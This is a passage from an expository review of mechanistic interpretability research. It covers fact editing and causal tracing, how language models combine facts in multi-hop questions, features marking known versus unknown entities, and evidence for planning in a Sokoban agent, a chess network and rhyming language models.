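Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*\*, and any key at right angles to *k* keeps its old value, so facts about other subjects should stay the same. The full method, called ROME, also allows for correlations between keys. In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after the edit.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

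ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds a strong effect for that fact.

The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, could recall. For many of these facts, the strongest tracing effects were in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. Yet edits at layer 6 produced on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested except the last produced more than 96%. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers.

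When nearly every edit works, there is little variation in success for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, which left plenty unexplained. Adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2%.

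One suggested explanation is that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and a change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing can still show which activations carry a fact during a run. But a successful edit to a layer's weights is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there, and it does not establish that the fact is stored in one place.

### From the subject to the answer

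In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) explained more of how a model gets from the subject of a prompt to the answer. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They describe three steps.

First, the early layers add information about the subject to the state at its last token. When Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to this state for "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In GPT-2 XL, the average embedding of the subject's tokens scored 4.1%, while the state at the last token reached nearly 50% in later layers. Zeroing the output of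 the early MLPs at that position reduced the score by about 88%, whereas zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found this by blocking attention from the last position to other words over a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but in later layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

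Finally, attention extracts the answer from the subject's state. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, attention in at least one layer promoted the model's eventual answer more than any other token at the last position. The MLPs did so for only 31.3%. In the subject's state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so attention was not simply copying the top-ranked token.

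The account is incomplete, because some attention heads hardly use the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend to the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right type. For a prompt about which country the Colosseum is in, such a head might raise the scores of Italy, France and Spain alike. Other components could raise Italy's score further because of its link with the Colosseum, giving it the highest total. This explains why wrong answers of the right type often have high scores. Preliminary results for larger models suggest that their relation heads depend more on the subject.

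### Whether the enriched subject is an intermediate representation

The enriched state clearly comes between the input and the answer, and the model uses it. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's state from an early layer instead, the rate at which attention extracted the answer fell by up to half. The state's content is less clearly intermediate, because it identifies the subject, which is the input, and carries many of the subject's properties, including the answer.

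Later layers might also use the state mainly to identify the subject. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the answer. The state only has to identify "Beats Music" for such a head to promote "Apple". The enriched subject is therefore best described as a representation of the subject and its properties, rather than a separate step between the question and the answer.

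If the model's hidden state at "Dallas" includes Texas, then Texas is the answer to the question of which state Dallas is in, but it is the bridge entity when the question is about that state's capital. The model may retrieve Texas in both cases, but Texas serves as an intermediate only if a later layer uses it to find Austin.

### States that affect whether the model answers

A model also needs a way to avoid answering when it has no fact to recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for states in Google's Gemma 2 models that mark whether the model knows about an entity. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

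Researchers using sparse autoencoders found one feature that is active mostly on known entities and another that is active mostly on unknown ones. Both features do this for all four kinds of entity tested. The "known" feature responds to LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. The "unknown" feature responds to an invented player called Wilson Brown and the invented title "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

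Altering these features changed the models' behavior. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-weight model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it normally declined to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it slightly less likely to decline, and in one case made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

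These interventions added vectors about twice as long as the model's usual residual stream vectors, so on their own they would be weak evidence about normal behaviour. But Ferrando and colleagues also altered the weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and the model then declined to answer far less often. This ablation doesn't rely on adding unusually large vectors.

The features also influence recall. Strengthening the "unknown" feature makes attention heads that normally extract facts attend less to the entity's name, even when the model has learned facts about the entity. Strengthening the "known" feature has the opposite effect. These features are a better candidate for an intermediate representation than the enriched subject, because they appear to represent whether the model can recall facts about the entity, which is neither the name in the question nor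 the answer. But they may represent something simpler, such as how familiar the name is, which usually correlates with whether the model can recall facts about the entity.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues carried out the best-known intervention on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activations down into features and traced how these affect one another. "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together these raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

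The prompt still contained "Dallas" during this experiment, so a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" would still have favoured the old answer. The features for the state must therefore influence the output strongly enough to override that link. One would also expect this result if later layers combine a state with a request for its capital.

The swap doesn't measure how much each route contributes in an ordinary run. Haiku also appears to have a direct link, and might still answer "Austin" if the Texas features were missing. The researchers chose which features to group as "Texas" and how strongly to insert the replacements. A detailed study of one prompt also can't show how often the model answers two-hop questions this way.

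### Shortcuts and late bridge entities

Other experiments, several of them recounted in *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggest that models often use a shortcut. Models sometimes answer a two-hop question correctly even though they get one of the two single facts wrong. They can also still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers have removed the first fact. If a model no longer places Dallas in Texas but still gives Austin as the capital of Dallas's state, it has probably linked Dallas and Austin in some other way.

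Models also fail to combine facts they know. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on MQuAKE, a set of questions that require two, three or four facts. Their counts imply the following failure rates on questions for which the model answered every single-fact question correctly:

| Facts needed | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 56% | 41% |
| Three | 73% | 59% |
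| Four | 81% | 59% |

One explanation is that the model finds the bridge entity too late. Suppose the weights that link Texas to Austin are in layer 10, but the model does not represent Texas until layer 15. The activations do not go back through layer 10, so the model cannot look up the capital there. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 by inserting a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one. Liu and colleagues report that this improved performance on multi-hop questions, as the explanation predicts. But the insertion also gives the state extra processing, so the improvement might have other causes.

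### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

If a model answers one hop at a time, the bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this with a method called Patchscopes. They took a state from the model's run on a question and inserted it into a prompt that describes several well-known entities and ends with a placeholder. They then checked whether the model's continuation named the bridge entity or the answer. They repeated this for each layer to find where each entity first became decodable.

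They looked for the first bridge entity at the subject's last token and the answer at the question's last token. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared in Llama 3 8B, for questions the model answered correctly. The last column covers only questions in which both were decodable, and gives the share in which the answer appeared before the first bridge entity.

| Facts needed | First bridge entity | Answer | Answer came first |
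|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

Liu and colleagues use the term "layer-order inversion" for cases where the answer appears before the bridge entity. On average, this occurred only for questions that need four facts, and they report no inversion for two-hop questions. But the answer came first in more than a third of the two-hop questions, so individual questions varied considerably. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average, however many facts the question needed.

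Two weaknesses of Patchscopes affect these results. The model processes the inserted state through its remaining layers before naming anything, so it could recall Texas during that second run from a state that only identified Dallas. A powerful probe can similarly compute the answer itself. States from early layers also tend to produce common names, such as those of large countries, which may match the answer by chance. When Liu and colleagues filtered out the least relevant outputs, the inversion for four-fact questions remained, but one filter shrank the gap from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

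They therefore also intervened on the model, running it normally on each question but replacing one state with its value from a run in which noise obscured the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early states near the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the subject's name, especially for questions that need more facts. In Llama 3 8B, the states near the end mattered much less than those at the subject.

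Liu and colleagues conclude that models do more than work through the hops in order. They propose that words near the end of a question can also trigger a guess at the answer, and that weaker models rely more on such guesses. This fits the intervention results, but it doesn't show that models don't use the bridge entity. A model could guess Austin early, separately work out that Dallas is in Texas, and use both results.

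### When knowing both facts is not enough

A network trained on invented facts offers a cleaner test, because researchers know everything it has seen. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, represented by made-up symbols. They gave each entity 20 random links to other entities, which made 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all these facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions.

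The two-hop questions in training used only 95% of the facts. The network learned the other 5% individually but never had to combine them with other facts. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on new two-hop questions. They also tested a "looped" network whose upper four layers have the same weights as its lower four.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
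| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | About 0% | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | About 0% | 84% |

The ordinary network could answer a two-hop question when it had never combined the first fact with another, but not when this was true of the second fact. A network with the same limitation could learn that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, yet fail to name the capital of the state containing Dallas because it had never used the second fact to complete a two-hop question.

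To find out why, Zhang and colleagues applied the unembedding to the network's states. By layer 5, the state at the first relation strongly favoured the bridge entity. Layers 6 to 8 then combined this entity with the second relation to produce the answer. But when the network learned a single fact, its lower layers already produced the answer and its upper layers only passed it on. Training therefore did not push the network to store an unpractised fact in the upper layers, where it would need it for the second hop.

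An attention-blocking experiment supports this account. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the preceding symbol in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on single facts hardly changed, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. The looped network avoids the problem because its upper layers share weights with the lower ones and so can use the facts stored in those weights. This account expands on the idea that the bridge entity arrives too late.

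The figures for the looped network are somewhat uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives only about 80% and 60%, rather than 97% and 84%, for questions that start with an unpractised fact. Zhang and colleagues also tested looped networks on natural-language questions built from real facts, and the networks got 62–66% right when both facts were unpractised. It is unclear how far the diagnosis applies to large commercial models, whose training text may use a familiar fact in many combinations. If it does apply, such models should do worst when the second fact is obscure.

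### Telling a bridge entity from a memorised pairing

The same transformer answered two-hop questions differently at different points in its training. Early in training, the unembedding revealed the answer at an earlier layer than the one where it clearly revealed the bridge entity. The network could answer the questions it had trained on but not new ones, so it had probably memorised which answer went with each question. Memorisation may sometimes also cause layer-order inversion in a larger model.

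Later, the network began to use the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues showed this by replacing the network's internal state with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. In the Dallas example, this is like taking the network's internal state after "Houston is in the state of" and inserting it into the question about Dallas. If the internal state represents Texas, the network should still answer "Austin". If it is specific to the city, the replacement should cause errors. Early in training, the replacement usually caused errors. Its success rate later rose together with the network's accuracy on new questions.

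Injecting noise instead of the replacement made the network fail, so the replacement must have supplied the information. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that has a different answer, so that state could not already have contained the right answer. The most convincing replacements came from unpractised facts, because the network had never seen a two-hop question that began with one of these and so could not have memorised the answer.

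A network that uses a bridge entity should therefore pass two tests. Its answer should stay the same when researchers replace the internal state representing that entity with one for the same entity from another source. Its answer should change to match when they insert an internal state for a different entity, as Lindsey and colleagues did with California. We would expect neither result if the network only linked Dallas directly to Austin. A network may also have both a bridge entity and a direct link, and the second test then shows which has more influence under the conditions of the experiment.

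To rule out the possibility that a network links a subject to an answer only because the words occur together, researchers must also control its training data. They can train it on made-up symbols with random links between them and leave the test questions out of training, so that only the two separate facts determine the right answer. For a model trained on ordinary text, they can search that text and discard every question whose subject and answer appear together in it, which would exclude the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics.

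This filter requires access to the training text, which most companies do not publish. It can also miss indirect links, such as a link to Austin from a group of Texan cities with similar embeddings. The filter could keep a question that the model answers through such a link, so researchers would still have to swap the model's internal states to find out whether it used Texas.

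## Whether networks form plans before they act

A network that answers the Dallas question by way of Texas internally represents a fact about the world. A network that acts over many steps may also represent actions it has not yet taken. Here, a plan is an internal state that represents future actions or their effects and influences the present action.

Behaviour can look planned even when the system has formed no plan. A robot that always keeps the wall on its left will get out of many mazes, and an observer might think it had worked out the route in advance. Its policy is reactive, because at each step it responds only to the wall beside it. If its camera showed the whole maze, a flexible enough probe might even decode its future turns by computing where the wall leads. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the similar example of a language model that outputs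 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no planning.

A network can also have a plan without having compared it with any other. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore set a stricter standard for planning, under which an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They applied this standard to a model-free agent, which had learned to act without being given a model of its environment or explicitly taught one. The theorem on general agents could not settle whether this agent plans, because it does not show that an agent predicts anything before a particular move.

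### An agent that pushes boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless early move can make a level unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues studied a DRC agent, a type that other researchers had introduced in 2019. Each of the agent's three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 activations for each of the 64 squares. Before every move, it updates these activations three times, in steps called ticks. DRC agents play better when they get extra time, which had already led people to suspect that they plan.

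Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers come from what the agent did in the rest of the level, so the probes have to predict its behaviour many moves ahead. A probe that reads only the 32 activations for one square has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, which is far too few for the probe to solve the puzzle on its own. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the board the agent sees instead of on its activations, and these probes did much worse. The control probes improved a lot when they could also read the eight neighbouring squares, but the probes on activations improved only a little.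 The agent therefore seems to store information about each square in the corresponding part of its memory.

### How the plan forms and changes

The decoded directions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but the agent tends to correct them over later ticks and moves. At the start of a level, the arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet, and several routes can grow during the same tick.

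The arrows also change in ways that suggest evaluation. In one level, they first traced the shortest route for a box to reach a target, which ran down a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target, then one route changed to a free target.

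To test whether the agent uses extra time to improve its plan, Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 more ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks, although the board had not changed. An agent that needed several ticks to take in the board might also show some improvement.

The researchers also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They gave each copy the five steps of thinking time and counted how many more levels it solved out of 1,000. The copies that gained most from the extra time were also those whose future behaviour the probes predicted best. This is consistent with the extra time helping by improving the arrows, but it is only a correlation, and many abilities improve together during training.

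### Making the agent take the long way round

The best evidence that the agent uses the arrows comes from interventions. Bush and colleagues built levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the activations for one square at the start of the long route. In one set of levels they edited the agent's own path, and in the other they edited the path of a box. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

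An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers added vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

| Edited path | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
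| Box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly work better, but the controls succeeded surprisingly often. Their results varied from one untrained probe to another, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can sometimes make the agent avoid it. The comparison is most convincing for boxes at layer 3, where the controls rarely worked.

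The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to find the rest. In the examples they show, the arrows changed to follow the long route before the agent had travelled it. This suggests that the researchers had changed a plan rather than just a turn at one square. But they renewed the "never" vectors at every step, so an agent that just avoided the marked squares as it reached them might have ended up on the long route too. The changed arrows count against this explanation, but the success rates alone do not rule it out.

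Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from an agent with a different architecture, and similar but preliminary evidence from an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

### Future moves in a chess network

Unlike a Sokoban player, a chess player has to allow for an opponent's moves. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally uses a separate program to search through possible continuations, with a neural network suggesting moves. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied the network without that program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and chooses a move in a single run.

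The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. Each has one winning line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's replies. In one example, moving a knight to g6 makes sense for White only because White's rook can give checkmate on h4 after a black pawn takes the knight.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed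 square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log-odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

The information also has to get from the third move's square to the first move's square, where the network scores the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often moves it there. When Jenner and colleagues set the head's attention value between those two squares to zero, the log-odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's 4,095 other values to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

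Leela therefore seems to meet the definition of having a plan in these puzzles, since a state that represents a later move affects which move it chooses now. Oddly, the square of the opponent's reply was not especially important. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter. They chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

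### A winning line that the network does not play

A plan can influence a decision without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to the state after each layer to see which move the network favoured there. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle or late layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move.

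They repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found the same pattern. The square of the third move was unusually important, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. So the network was looking ahead, and this raised the probability of the winning move, but not by enough for the network to choose it. In 87% of the puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

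Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. They tested this by pushing the activations at layer 13 in a direction that reduces the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 it had solved before, so the change did not improve its play uniformly.

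### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces one token at a time, but it may choose a later word in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

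The features for the candidate last words also affected the words before them in the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words before the last one changed to suit "habit". The researchers also suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted one for "green". This changed the probabilities for the last word only if they did it at the line break.

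In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, inserting "green" produced shelves of stories that were "vibrant and green", while inserting "rabbit" produced stories that made pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". The model built a different line around each word, which is hard to explain if the feature acts only when the model picks the last word.

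The inserted words often did not rhyme with the first line. The experiment therefore shows what such a state can do once it is present, but gives less evidence about how the model normally chooses a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some features.

### Rhymes in open models

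Hanna and Ameisen divide planning in language models into two parts. In forward planning, a state causes the model to output a particular word later on. In backward planning, the state also shapes the earlier words so that they lead up to that word. Suppose a model that is about to complete "The capital of Texas" already has a state for Austin at the word "Texas". Removing that state might stop the model from naming Austin two words later, which would make it forward planning. But the state is probably not the reason the next word is "is". Only backward planning meets the definition of a plan used here, which requires the future word to influence the present one.

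Hanna and Ameisen found simple backward planning in Qwen3, a family of open models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because the word after that is "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", but the version with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Ablating its features for the planned noun made it worse at this. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five often corrected the mistake.

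The same models did little backward planning in couplets. The researchers weakened the features for the first line's rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly good given that they normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. To see whether the rest of the line had adapted, the researchers removed its last word and had the model complete it again while still promoting the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme no more often than when it completed the original line. It seems to write most of the line first, then use attention near the end to retrieve the sound to match.

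A rhyme can also be decodable at the line break even if the model doesn't use the information at that position. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) decoded the coming rhyme there in the largest models they tested from three families. But when they replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of its lines. The effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which produced the new rhyme only when the researchers replaced the state at the last word of the first line.

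In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for planning at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and found none. Inserting a word's feature there made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but left the rhyme at the end unchanged. This search might have missed features for planned words, because it selected features that directly promote a word. So Jacopin also replaced the entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. This is strong evidence against a plan at the line break in these small models, but little evidence about a model as large as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

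*What's the plan?* (2026) nevertheless claims evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. It counts a model as planning forward if its state at the end of the first line represents the target rhyme, and it also requires evidence of backward planning. The first requirement is easy to meet, because a state at the word "light" that makes a later line end in "night" may represent only the sound of "light", which is a property of the input. The case for planning therefore depends on whether the state also changes the words before the rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen's results for couplets were mostly negative on this point.

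### Early commitment or a choice between alternatives

Even a state that shapes the words before the rhyme may only show that the model chose the rhyming word early. A model that chose "rabbit" because it sounds like "grab it" would pass the same tests as one that had considered how a line about a rabbit would turn out. Claude did have features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, so it represented more than one candidate. But the first line may have activated both words, and the model may then have used the more strongly activated one.

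To show that a network evaluates its options, researchers would need to find states that represent how well each option would turn out, then alter one and see whether the choice changes. None of these experiments does this. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the chess network Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences of moves. This goes beyond following a single line, but a network could consider several sequences without choosing between them by their results.

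Leela sometimes finds the winning move in a puzzle but chooses a different one. Its network also estimates the chances of winning from any position it receives. For these failed puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after the winning move and the position after the move it had chosen. It rated the first more highly in 97% of cases. The network could therefore usually evaluate the two results correctly when given each position separately, even though it had chosen the worse move from the original position.

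The Sokoban agent comes closest to evaluating a plan, because the arrows along a bad route disappear and arrows along a workable route replace them before the agent has tried either. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the agent predicting that the first route would fail. Their evidence is a set of selected examples, many from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see. The agent might instead have learned to drop routes that pass through certain arrangements of walls and boxes, without predicting what would happen there. One could test this by finding the state that represents the corridor on the first route as blocked and changing it to "clear" while the agent is still deciding. If the agent rejected that route because it predicted failure, the arrows should return to it.

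## Which tasks depend on an intermediate and which do not

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use an internal representation of Texas when it names the capital, and to choose some rhymes before it writes the line. It might do many other tasks without an intermediate step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such differences in later Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, by making the same change to a model's internal states during different tasks. They conclude that a small group of states is important when a model has to report information or reason with it, but hardly matters for routine tasks such as continuing a text.

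### States that a model could put into words

The researchers found these states with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words a model becomes more likely to output, either next or later in the text, when one of its internal states changes slightly. For a state at layer ℓ and token position *t*, a table of derivatives called a Jacobian gives the effect of each activation on each activation in the final residual stream, at the same position or a later one, *t*′. The researchers computed these tables for 1,000 passages of text and averaged them:

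*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub>/∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> over all passages and all positions with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

A state is read by multiplying it by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the unembedding. Many earlier studies applied the unembedding directly, which works well in late layers but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier ones, because the network encodes words differently at different depths.

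Averaging over many texts helps the lens to reveal intermediates rather than answers. Suppose a model has to say how many legs a spider has. Strengthening its state for "spider" might make "8" more likely in this prompt, but in most other texts it would make the model more likely to mention spiders, and the average mostly preserves this second effect. By contrast, a lens trained to predict the model's output tends to skip to the answer. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, such a lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers as percentages of the network's depth.)

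The J-lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than activations, so a mixture of enough directions could match almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. A state's J-space component is the closest such sum, and it typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. J-lens readings are useful only from about layer 38 to layer 92. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers just show the next token.

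The limit of 25 roughly matches the number of directions the researchers found active at once, but they call it somewhat arbitrary. A different limit would change what counts as inside the J-space.

### Turning a spider into an ant

When Sonnet 4.5 received the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's states and left the rest alone. As a simple example, suppose that "spider" points along the first of three activations and "ant" along the second, and that the state is (3, 0.5, 2). The swap turns it into (0.5, 3, 2). In general, the new state is

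*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*),

where *V* contains the two directions, *c* is the amount of each in *h*, and σ exchanges the two amounts. In the example, *c* is (3, 0.5), so the state changes by −2.5 along "spider" and by 2.5 along "ant". The researchers do not have to choose a strength, as they would in steering, but they did make the swap at every token position and over a range of layers.

Swapping out "spider" changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, considers whether the J-space only records work that the network does elsewhere, as a scoreboard records a game without affecting it. If that were true of "spider", the answer would have stayed at "8".

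Similar swaps changed a rhyme and a choice. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote a second line ending in "coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before that line began. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word also affected the word before it. In another test, the model read a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, was told whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and then had to repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and exchanging these states between the versions reversed both choices. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one the model followed appeared strongly in the lens.

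A sum with two hidden steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, gives more precise evidence. In Opus 4.5, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer, because 63 + 7 = 70. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer, because 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. Since 63 led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, it was not just pushing the model towards one output. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition outside the J-space, even though later steps in the same sum use it.

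The researchers also tried 50 two-hop questions, replacing each intermediate with a random one of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new intermediate in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in depth than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" partly contains "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

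### What the rest of the state contributes

If the J-space component is such a small part of a state, the rest might carry the intermediate just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate without using the J-lens. To build the one for China, for example, they averaged the model's states over prompts that hint at China in different ways and contain different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split each direction into a J-space component, which made up roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder, then swapped each part on 90 two-hop questions.

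| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers held the original concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values during the swap. The remainder then had very little effect, so most of its 28% seems to come from later layers converting it into J-space form. So although most of the information about an intermediate is outside the J-space, most of its influence on these answers passes through the J-space. One reason may be that the MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones.

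The model can also use the same internal state to answer several questions. When the researchers replaced France with China in that state, the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to fit China. These prompts mention France, so the state represents the input rather than an intermediate. But its effect depends on the question, which suggests it is more than a simple relay.

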